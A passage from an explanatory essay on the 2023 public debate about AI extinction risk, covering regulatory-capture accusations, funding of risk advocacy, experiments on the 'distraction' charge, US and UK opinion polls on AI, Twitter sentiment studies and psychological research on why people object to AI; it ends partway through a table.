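Andrew Ng, a cofounder of the research team Google Brain, gave the bootlegger theory more weight in October 2023. According to Business Insider, he told The Australian Financial Review that the biggest technology companies hoped talk of extinction would bring strict regulation and shut out competitors. OODA Loop quoted him as saying that some companies would "rather not have to try to compete with open source", meaning AI models that anyone can download and adapt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also attacked people who called AI an extinction threat, Business Insider reported in *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). He too suspected an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies get the government to write rules that suit them.

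Both men were respected researchers with interests of their own. LeCun's employer gave away its main AI models, so restrictions on open models would have hurt it. Ng had cofounded two education companies, DeepLearning.AI and Coursera, and had been chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese company Baidu, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Having such interests doesn't show that LeCun and Ng were insincere, or that the executives they accused were.

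The capture theory can explain why Altman might sign the extinction statement. It explains Hinton's signature much less well, since he had given up his job at Google and said he did so to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio and Russell were professors with no leading AI company to protect.

Critics also disagreed about what the companies wanted. In June 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that the image of an all-powerful AI helped technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Ng thought the companies were using that fear to get more regulation. If seeking regulation and avoiding it both count as self-interest, no position a company takes on regulation could count against the charge.

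In their essay *AI Risks* (2023), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote that Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, were both pushing for regulations that smaller competitors would struggle to afford. Meanwhile, large American companies asked the European Union to exempt their general-purpose AI from its strictest requirements. This fits the capture theory well, since the companies seem to have wanted rules that burdened others. But none of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement, so a company could evidently pursue favourable rules without predicting human extinction.

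### Who paid for the warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's review of 2023 for Techdirt focused more on donors than on companies. She argued that the fear of extinction came from a well-funded network linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. By her count, effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She wrote that nearly 90 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's funds had come from Musk, and over 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

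Weiss-Blatt traced the result from newspapers to lobbyists to politicians. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took part in a US Senate forum on AI. In the House of Lords, Connor Leahy, who ran a small AI company and doubted that humanity would survive the century, proposed a global "kill switch". Weiss-Blatt also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calculated that the half billion dollars could have saved 100,000 people from malaria.

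This account helps explain how a once obscure worry reached governments so quickly. It doesn't show that the worry was mistaken, because donors who believe in a danger will pay people to study it whether or not it is real, just as cancer charities pay oncologists. Weiss-Blatt's count of the money also leaves out what companies spend on promoting AI and lobbying for it. And she acknowledged that many signers of the pause letter did not believe in existential risk, so the network cannot explain why they signed.

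Her concern about influence still deserves an answer, because a few rich donors can decide which of many possible dangers has full-time advocates, and voters have no say in the choice. Pinker's malaria calculation raises a related problem, although it proves less than he wanted. The half a billion dollars spent on AI risk over nearly a decade was wasted if the risk is negligible, but it was cheap if the risk is even a small fraction of what Koppel feared.

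### The charge of distraction

Schneier and Sanders thought people could recognise the camps in this debate by their vocabulary. They called those who spoke of AI "safety" the doomsayers, and put Hinton and Bengio among them. The reformers spoke of ethics or integrity and worried about biased policing, sexist hiring software and badly paid data workers. The warriors spoke of national security and a race with China. Schneier and Sanders sided mostly with the reformers. They noticed that many leading reformers were women, people of colour or LGBTQ, and thought these critics had often been harmed by algorithms themselves.

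A person's vocabulary is a rough guide to what they will ask a government to do, but it did not reliably predict who signed the pause letter. Winfield signed the letter, which the safety camp wrote, though he was angriest about the treatment of data workers, a reformer's cause. Schneier and Sanders were unfair to the doomsayers in places. They brought up Musk's reported views on who should have children, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

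The reformers' main charge was that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Emily Bender, who had helped to coin "stochastic parrot", and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued this in Scientific American, as did Nature's editors in a June editorial. The argument depends on attention being scarce, so that if senators spend an afternoon on whether AI might take over the world, they cannot spend it on a man arrested because of faulty face recognition.

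The Future of Life Institute replied that the two kinds of problem were not mutually exclusive, and that it had supported European legislation and other efforts to deal with present harms. The first footnote of its letter cites both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). The latter argues that today's AI may raise the risk of extinction indirectly, by making other dangers worse. On that view, someone who fears extinction has an extra reason to care about present harms. Price likewise thought that good regulation would have to deal with both kinds of problem. These are reasons why people should not be distracted from present harms, but the reformers had claimed that people were in fact being distracted, and that claim needs evidence.

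### Testing the distraction charge

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. All three had American participants, and the second also had British ones. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

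Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. If the distraction charge were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences that Hoes and Gilardi found.

| Experiment | What participants rated about immediate harms | Scale | Difference after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
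|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Their impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Their likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Their impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Their likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P values are adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses, and a few would probably look true by chance. A value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant. Only one difference in the table is significant, and it is evidence against the distraction charge, because people who had read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The fall in perceived impact in the second experiment supports the charge but narrowly misses the threshold, and it did not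 recur in the third and largest experiment.

The extinction headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in the third experiment still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes does not seem to have wanted a result that favoured the doomsayers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post that welcomed the finding, quotes her calling the existential worry "sci-fi doom".

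This is good evidence that a handful of alarming headlines does not make people indifferent to bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the reformers' larger complaint. Participants can rate every danger highly, while senators have to choose which hearings to hold and foundations which grants to make. The experiments also measured reactions to a single exposure, so they could not capture the effect of a year of news coverage.

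The 2025 review *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts the experimental result for individuals but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators unsettled. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The charge is poorly supported for the public, but it remains plausible for institutions until someone measures how officials and funders divided their time and money.

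### Sincere and strategic alarm

Both people who were frightened and people who found it useful to appear so could sign a warning, so what they gave up is better evidence of sincerity than their signatures. Hinton, who gave up a job to warn about AI, is harder to suspect than someone whose company benefits from the warning. It also matters whether a person warned before there was anything to gain, and whether executives say the same things in private as they say to senators.

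Andreessen advised people to ignore what alarmed AI builders said and watch what they did. They look bad by that standard. Hendrycks became an adviser to the AI company that Musk founded the same year he signed the pause letter. None of the companies whose heads signed the extinction statement stopped developing more powerful models.

But a frightened executive might also keep building if he expects his rivals to carry on regardless, because stopping alone would leave the technology to people he trusts less. Benjamin Kuipers, another computer scientist who signed the pause letter, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. The Future of Life Institute suspected that the companies would welcome a pause if it applied to everyone. Executives might therefore keep building whether or not their warnings were sincere, so the fact that they did is little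 evidence either way.

Their attitude to rules that would bind everyone is better evidence of their motives. An executive who builds AI only because his rivals do should welcome a limit that outsiders can verify and nobody can escape. An opportunist would prefer a rule that his company can easily meet but a start-up can't. The requests for exemptions in Europe look more like opportunism, although a company can sincerely fear AI and still think a particular law is badly drafted.

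The campaigners have been more consistent. The Future of Life Institute followed its call for a pause with a 2025 statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. In 2026 the institute also worked with the state of Florida on a system for reporting harm from AI companion apps, and supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. An organisation that depends on donations has reason to keep campaigning, so persistence alone doesn't prove that its staff are sincere. But their work to help people report present harms makes it less likely that they meant to draw attention away from those harms.

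## How far public opinion moved in 2023

Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023. The share who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, according to Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington. Pew's surveys are the best evidence of how the public's views changed.

### Pew's concerned-or-excited question

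Pew told people that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. It then asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew randomised the order of the first two answers to avoid favouring either.

Pew Research Center surveyed 11,201 adults from 31 July to 6 August 2023, according to its *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. They belonged to a panel that Pew recruits mainly by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and Pew gives a tablet to members without internet access. The survey therefore used a probability sample, which is drawn at random from the population. By contrast, anyone may join an opt-in panel, and those who do may differ from everyone else in ways that a pollster can't see or correct.

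Pew's method also has a weakness, which is that few of the people it invites end up taking part. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, reported that 88 per cent of panel members answered the December 2022 survey, but the response rate was only 4 per cent after counting everyone who had ignored the original invitation or later dropped out. Pew adjusts its results to match the population on age, education, party and other characteristics, but people who agree to join may still be unusually relaxed or anxious about technology. Any such bias probably affected both surveys in the same way, so it would distort the level of concern more than the change.

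The table gives the percentages from Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023).

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | under 1 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 1 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 2 |

Between December and August, the concerned group grew by 14 points and the share giving no answer grew by one. The mixed group shrank by ten points and the excited group by five. Individuals could have moved in different ways to produce these totals. Some excited people may have gone straight to being concerned, or they may have cooled to mixed feelings while about a third of the people who already had mixed feelings became mainly concerned. At least 15 adults in 100 must have changed their answer, and most of the newly concerned probably had mixed feelings before, since few people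 were excited in December.

The change is too large to be due to chance, because the December survey's margin of error was 1.4 points and the August sample was slightly larger. Alec Tyson, who helped run the surveys, told TechNewsWorld that the shift was notable for an eight-month period.

The lack of change between 2021 and 2022 is less certain, because in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and the longer phrase may have affected people's answers. Pew used identical wording in December 2022 and August 2023.

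### Who became more worried

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that concern rose in every age group.

| Age | More concerned, 2022 | More concerned, 2023 | More excited, 2022 | More excited, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 19 | 17 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 18 | 13 |
| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 14 | 7 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 10 | 4 |

The increases range from 13 to 16 points across age groups. The margin of error for the youngest group was more than four points in December, so there is no good evidence that any group moved further than another. Older people were more worried both before and after the increase.

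Concern about AI rose as much among people over 65 as in any other age group. If people were mainly afraid of losing their own jobs, it should have risen least among the over-65s, because most of them have retired. They can worry about their grandchildren's jobs, but fear for one's own livelihood, which explains a good deal about illustrators and screenwriters, can't be the main reason their concern rose.

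Concern about AI rose between the two surveys as more people heard a lot about it. The share who had heard a lot grew from 26 to 33 per cent, and the share who were mainly concerned rose by 16 points in that group and by 19 points among people who had heard a little. In August, people who had heard a lot were still less likely to be mainly concerned than those who had heard a little, at 47 per cent compared with 58 per cent, but that gap alone doesn't show that hearing about AI reassures people.

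The two groups probably differ for other reasons. Kennedy and colleagues gave people a six-question quiz on everyday uses of AI, and 53 per cent of those with a postgraduate degree answered every question correctly, compared with 14 per cent of those with a high school education or less. People who follow AI closely tend to be richer and better educated, and they may have less to fear from it. If both groups had kept their December opinions, the spread of awareness would have slightly lowered the national figure.

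Concern also rose by similar amounts in both parties between 2021 and 2023. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in both years (Tech Brew, 2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) puts Democrats at 31 per cent in 2021 and 46 per cent in 2023, and its figures imply 59 per cent for Republicans in 2023. The gap between the parties had closed by 2025.

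Even in August 2023, people were less gloomy about particular uses of AI than about AI in general. Forty-nine per cent told Pew that it did more to help than hurt people looking for products online, and only 15 per cent thought the reverse. More people expected it to help doctors and carmakers than to hurt them. The main exception was privacy, where 53 per cent thought AI did more harm than good and 10 per cent thought it did more good than harm. On each of the eight uses Pew asked about, at least a third of people weren't sure.

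### Older questions and other countries

Pew's series began in 2021. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) covers a longer period because it repeated questions from Monmouth's 2015 survey, including one that another company had asked in 1987. Monmouth's interviewers telephoned a random sample of 805 adults between 26 and 30 January 2023, about a week before Microsoft opened the preview of its Bing chatbot.

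The oldest poll question was whether AI would do society more good than harm. The share who expected more good fell from 20 per cent in 1987 to 11 per cent in 2015 and 9 per cent in 2023. The share who expected more harm hardly changed, at 39, 42 and 41 per cent, while the share who expected equal amounts of both grew from 29 per cent in 1987 to 46 per cent in 2023. Pessimism about work was already widespread in 2015, when 72 per cent thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. In 2023, 73 per cent thought so.

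Fear for humanity's survival did increase. The share of Monmouth's respondents who were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 55 per cent in January 2023, and the share who were very worried rose from 16 to 25 per cent. The margin of error was a large 5.7 points, but the 11-point increase is probably real. It happened before Sydney, the pause letter and the extinction statement, so none of them can have caused it. Monmouth had no figures for the years in between, so the fear may have grown slowly since 2015 or quickly in the two months after ChatGPT's release.

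Sixty per cent of respondents told Monmouth they had heard of products like ChatGPT. But in late March, 62 per cent of Americans still had little or no knowledge of ChatGPT itself, according to the Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT*.

British surveys also found growing pessimism. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation ran a tracking survey of more than 4,000 adults in summer 2022 and another in August 2023. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, its report on the second survey, found that a growing share of people expected AI to have a negative effect on society overall. When asked for one word about AI, people often chose "scary", "worry" or "unsure". UKAuthority reported that 45 per cent feared AI would take jobs and 34 per cent feared humans would lose control of it, although most people were neutral about its overall effect.

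The British figures on awareness show why it is risky to compare different surveys. In the 2022 tracker, 56 per cent of adults said they could explain AI at least partly. When the tracker repeated the question in August 2023, the figure was 66 per cent. Awareness had certainly grown, probably by about ten points. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had put the figure at 72 per cent in May 2023. Comparing that with the 2022 tracker gives a rise of 16 points in under a year, but the extra six points may have come from the change of survey.

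*Public Awareness, Opinions And Expectations About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an ONS analysis of July to October 2023, found that twice as many adults thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits as thought the opposite. Yet the ONS's *Public opinions and social trends, Great Britain* (2023) reported that in November 38 per cent agreed that AI would benefit them personally and 47 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, which suggests that many people in Britain had no settled view.

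Americans may have been unusually worried. When Pew put its question to people in 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34 per cent were mainly concerned, compared with about half of Americans (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*).

### Polls on a pause

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 American adults on the pause letter's proposal and found that 69 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which it adjusts to resemble the population. Its question mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears of "profound risks", and critics suspected that this wording made people more likely to agree.

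YouGov tested the suspicion a few days later by randomly giving 1,000 people one of three versions. Later in April the research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question of 2,444 people from Prolific, another opt-in source, and used a statistical model to estimate what the whole population thought. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, also commissioned a YouGov poll, whose result appears in AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023).

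| Poll | What the question mentioned | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its signers' fears | 69 | 13 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its signers' fears | 61 | 19 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter, its signers' fears and its critics | 60 | 20 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Only the proposed pause | 57 | 22 |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Technology leaders on both sides | 51 | 25 |
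| AI Policy Institute | A legally enforced pause on advanced research | 49 | 25 |

YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference. About 330 people saw each version, which gives a margin of error of roughly five points, so the four-point gap between the highest and lowest support could easily be chance. The fall from 69 to 61 per cent is more interesting, because the question was worded identically. The second poll covered only citizens and came a few days later. It also asked about human extinction first, which would be more likely to raise support for a pause than to lower it. The first poll's large sample did not make its result reliable, because questioning more people from an opt-in panel doesn't correct for who joins it.

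The answer options affected the results more than the arguments did. In a YouGov poll on 3 April, 18 per cent were unsure about a pause. AI Impacts lists another YouGov poll that found 80 per cent support, with almost nobody undecided. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, and 20 per cent chose it.

The same thing happened when pollsters asked about the speed of AI development. The AI Policy Institute found that 72 per cent wanted to slow it down and 12 per cent wanted to speed it up. In a poll by the research company Public First, only 33 per cent wanted to slow down, because 39 per cent chose to continue at about the same pace. But people who wanted more caution outnumbered those who wanted less in every poll, and that is a safer conclusion than any of the percentages.

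### Polls on extinction and harm

In the same poll of 3 April, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Its second poll found the same, even though it had removed the earlier questions that might have frightened people. This is more stable than the figures for a pause, but other answers in the second poll suggest that people were not expressing firm beliefs:

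- AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war.
- Only 43 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than were concerned about its ending through nuclear weapons.
- A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion.

People can also worry about something without thinking it likely. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 per cent of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. It also asked people to guess how others would answer, in case some were hiding opinions that might sound foolish. Their average guess for the ten-year question was 18 per cent, twice the share who held the view themselves. Some people may have concealed their fears, or they may just have overestimated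 everyone else's. AI Impacts found two surveys on extinction by 2100 in which the median estimates were 1 and 15 per cent, and thought people might not have real opinions on the subject.

The polls conflicted even on whether the old or the young were more afraid. In Monmouth's survey, 61 per cent of people aged 55 and over worried about AI as a threat to human existence, compared with 46 per cent of those under 35. In YouGov's second poll, 60 per cent of people under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 30 per cent of those over 65. Monmouth's result is easier to believe, because it came from a probability sample and fits the age pattern in Pew's surveys. Young people on YouGov's panel were also much more concerned than old people about asteroids and aliens, so many of them may simply have been more willing to say they were concerned.

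Poll results differed most on whether AI would do more good than harm. In January, 9 per cent told Monmouth that it would, compared with 48 per cent in Rethink Priorities' April poll. Opinion can't have improved that much in three months, particularly when Pew found concern rising over the same period. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to call the effects equal. Monmouth had also described AI as computers able to "think for themselves", which may have made people imagine a hostile robot. The difference between a telephone poll and an opt-in website probably mattered too, but nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

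### Why Twitter looked so cheerful

Studies of Twitter, now called X, found much more positive attitudes. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, collected tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT from 5 December 2022 to 10 June 2023. They removed duplicates, advertisements and the most prolific accounts, which left 314,645 tweets. A language model trained to recognise positive and negative messages classed 35 per cent of these as positive, 46 per cent as neutral and 19 per cent as negative. The negative share fell from 22 per cent in December to 14 per cent in June, while Pew found that concern about AI rose sharply between December and August.

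*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) covers about three million English tweets about tools such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, posted up to 26 March 2023. It identifies users' occupations from their profiles and compares the tone of these tweets with the usual tone of tweets by people in the same occupation. Most occupations were more positive about generative AI than about other subjects. Illustrators were by far the most negative, and they and other artists complained mainly about copyright and the use of artworks without consent. This supports the illustrators' own account of their protest, using tweets they wrote unprompted rather than answers to a union's questionnaire.

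People in occupations more exposed to AI, by one measure, were more positive about it, which seems to count against the view that opponents were defending their work. But the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the illustrators were excluded. The measure also didn't separate jobs that AI might replace from jobs it might make easier.

The tweets differ from the random samples partly because people tweet when they have something to say. Someone who is vaguely uneasy about AI may never tweet about it, but Pew asks everyone on its panel. Many of the most talkative users also had something to sell, and marketing was among the most common topics in the #ChatGPT tweets. Miyazaki and colleagues found that the tone of AI tweets improved after ChatGPT's release mainly because of people promoting cryptocurrencies. They saw no change in tone when individuals began tweeting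 about generative AI.

Koonchanok and colleagues labelled 1,000 tweets by hand and found that their model had probably undercounted negative tweets and overcounted positive ones. This error affects the overall level of negativity more than its fall over time. Negativity may have fallen because critics lost interest in the hashtag while enthusiasts and marketers kept using it, though the researchers did not track individual users.

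Most importantly, the tweets were about a product, while Pew asked about AI's growing place in daily life. Someone can enjoy a chatbot's rap lyrics and still worry about where the technology is leading. By August 2023, a third of the British public used chatbots at least monthly, even as expectations of AI's effect on society worsened. The Twitter studies are therefore good evidence that many users enjoyed ChatGPT, but not that the public was content with AI.

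### Timing, policy and strength of feeling

Pew published no answers to its question from between December 2022 and August 2023, so its figures can't separate the effects of Sydney, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement from those of people's own experience with ChatGPT. The jump in 2023 would fit a panic spread by journalists and campaigners, and also a sensible reaction to a technology people were seeing for the first time.

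The published totals also don't show which individuals changed their minds. Both surveys used the same panel, so many people probably answered both, and Pew could compare each person's two sets of answers. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether people who tried ChatGPT became more worried than those who only read about it.

It is harder to tell whether people's views on policy changed. YouGov first polled on a pause after the letter had proposed one, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. In January, 55 per cent of respondents told Monmouth they favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In April, Rethink Priorities put support at 70 per cent. The two pollsters also got very different results on whether AI would do more good than harm, so the gap is weak evidence of a trend.

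AI was also not most people's main worry. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about its negative effects. AI Impacts noted that fewer than 1 per cent considered AI the most important political issue, though the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) reported that 83 per cent of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Pew's question measures only which of two feelings is stronger, so it can't show how strong the new concern was.

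## What opponents object to

Pew's surveys show that many Americans became more worried about AI in 2023, but not what they objected to. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out by running experiments and asking people what would change their minds.

Some objections are performance-based and would go away if AI worked better, more safely or more cheaply. Others are principle-based and would remain however well it worked. A patient who turns down an AI therapist because it gives bad advice has a performance-based objection, while one who thinks that only another person should hear his troubles has a principle-based one. An objection that would remain even if AI improved could come from grief or self-interest as well as moral conviction, because a better machine would only make things worse for someone grieving for human uniqueness or a copywriter who fears for her income.

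### Threatened uniqueness

Bratton's theory that AI upsets people's picture of themselves is the part of the grief account that psychologists can most easily test. Santoro and Monin (2023) tested it in five studies with 5,111 participants. They began discussing the subject when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players at the board game Go. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports their impression that people sounded defensive about such milestones and soon turned to what AI still couldn't do.

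Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI already shared ten, such as using language, using logic and recognising faces. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. They first asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

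In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and about 400 others read one about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees. Santoro and Monin then tested whether participants were merely guessing what the researchers wanted, or reacting to any nonhuman thing with humanlike traits. The effect still appeared, even when they told participants only that AI was improving.

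Santoro and Monin called this the "AI Effect", a name computer scientists already used for the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. People once thought chess required intelligence, but when a computer won at chess, many decided that chess was only calculation. Santoro and Monin studied what counts as human rather than what counts as intelligence. They had expected participants to downgrade logic and language in much the same way, but participants considered those attributes as essential as before. Participants placed more value on what machines lacked without dismissing what machines could do, which is a milder reaction than the one Bratton called denial.

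Santoro and Monin assigned the articles at random, so they can say that reading about AI caused the change. But they measured ideas about human nature, not hostility to AI, and someone who decides that love matters more than logic may still be happy to let machines handle logic. Participants also read the articles in the months before ChatGPT made LLMs widely known. In an article for SPSP, a professional society for social psychologists, Santoro and Monin noted this and wondered whether regular users would still feel threatened. The experiments therefore make it plausible that news about AI in 2023 unsettled people's sense of what is special about humans, but they don't show that this turned anyone against AI.

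### Art with an AI label

Experiments on art come closer to measuring hostility. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found that people value the same artwork less when they believe AI made it. The researchers ran four experiments with 1,708 participants and registered their plan for one of them in advance. According to VU Amsterdam's *Artworks created by AI are considered as less creative*, participants evaluated two artworks to which the researchers had randomly assigned the labels "AI" and "human". Participants found work with the AI label less creative and felt less awe at it. UBC News' *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) reports that this was true of both paintings and music.

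The labels were assigned at random, so differences in quality cannot explain why people disliked the pictures labelled as AI-made. The bias was stronger among people who thought creativity was uniquely human, and Millet and colleagues concluded that participants were defending a shaken belief that humans are special.

That conclusion goes further than the results. Someone who believes that only humans can be creative will naturally call a machine's painting less creative, whether or not she feels threatened by it. People also care how a work was made. An audience that applauds a pianist may not applaud a player piano for the same notes, and a collector will pay far less for a perfect forgery. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* pointed out that the experiments had not established why people with stronger beliefs about human creativity rated AI work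 lower, and that all participants came from two Western countries.

The bias also predates the backlash. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki, 2025) lists similar findings going back to 2018. The bias can't by itself explain why opposition grew so quickly after 2022, although it could have turned into opposition once AI pictures were widespread. The experiments show that people with no commissions to lose can still dislike AI art, so illustrators, who complained about consent and payment, could expect some sympathy from the public.

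### Moral conviction

The strongest evidence that some people object to AI on principle comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and several colleagues. They wanted to know how far people resist AI because they think using it is wrong, rather than unwise or inconvenient.

They first measured how much moral language accompanied AI in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The amount was comparable to that for vaccines and genetically modified food, both of which have long attracted moral opposition. A summary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, ranks AI above both and dates the sharpest spike to within weeks of ChatGPT's release. This part of the research covers the backlash most directly. But journalists write headlines, so a headline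 about a bishop who condemns AI is little evidence of whether readers agree with him.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent of participants opposed it outright. Most of these opponents had views that psychologists regard as signs of moral conviction. They would oppose the use however large the benefits and however small the risks. They also thought that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere, whatever other people believed.

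In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses covered: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI. The exception was chatbots, which is important because a chatbot set off the backlash.

People who opposed one use of AI also tended to oppose the others. The researchers found that a single underlying attitude explained the answers better than a separate judgement about each use. Yet opponents typically gave practical reasons for their views. Inzlicht and those who agree with him see these reasons as rationalisations. According to the summary on Marginal Revolution, someone who offers three reasons against AI that each fail under mild scrutiny is expressing a feeling.

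The last study tested whether these convictions affected behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back after either 75 or 573 days and gave them a task on which using AI would have helped them. Use of AI was 42 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in participants' earlier moralisation scores. People who moralised AI more were more willing to forgo its help, which would be hard to explain if they had only been trying to sound principled in a survey.

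It doesn't show that their stated reasons were a cover for feelings. People may give practical reasons because they expect those to persuade a stranger. Someone who distrusts AI companies may oppose everything they sell, and so show the same consistent opposition without starting from a moral intuition. Some participants may also have refused to believe that an AI could have benefits without any risks, and answered about the AI they knew.

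Some complaints also do not depend on AI's benefits. An illustrator who objects to a company training on her pictures without permission can truthfully say that proof that its product is useful would not change her mind. In a survey, she would count as insensitive to consequences, even though she has a specific complaint that a licence might settle.

Inzlicht is more critical of such opponents. In the announcement of a talk, Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), he argued that moral conviction makes people ignore evidence and treat an open empirical question as settled. That is a danger when the question is empirical, such as whether an AI tool gives accurate legal advice. It is less of a danger when someone thinks a machine should never sentence a person to prison, because that objection doesn't depend on the machine's accuracy. Oldemburgo de Mello accepts in *Some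 Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that a non-negotiable objection to AI could be reasonable, but questions whether it is, given what people know about AI.

In his introduction to that essay, Inzlicht stresses that people who moralise AI are a minority, even if a loud one. Another poll supports him. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports that in early 2025, 39 per cent of 1,000 people considered AI neither moral nor immoral. Thirty-six per cent thought it more immoral than moral, but only 8 per cent called it extremely immoral.

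The moralisation research only weakly supports the grief account. Someone who feels that AI diminishes humanity might well become an immovable opponent, but so might someone who isn't sad and has thought carefully about consent or accountability. The researchers did not measure a sense of loss, so their results can't distinguish between these two kinds of opponent.

### Better and cheaper machines

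Simon Friis and James Riley at Harvard reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in their October 2025 working paper, "Performance or Principle". They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated each job on their list twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than a human at lower cost. Friis and Riley also built a scale of moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for a job is inherently wrong whatever the benefits.

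According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in the economics blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), the public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with current AI and 58 per cent with better, cheaper AI. About 12 per cent of occupations remained off-limits on moral grounds. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| Public attitude to automating an occupation | Share of occupations (%) |
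|---|---|
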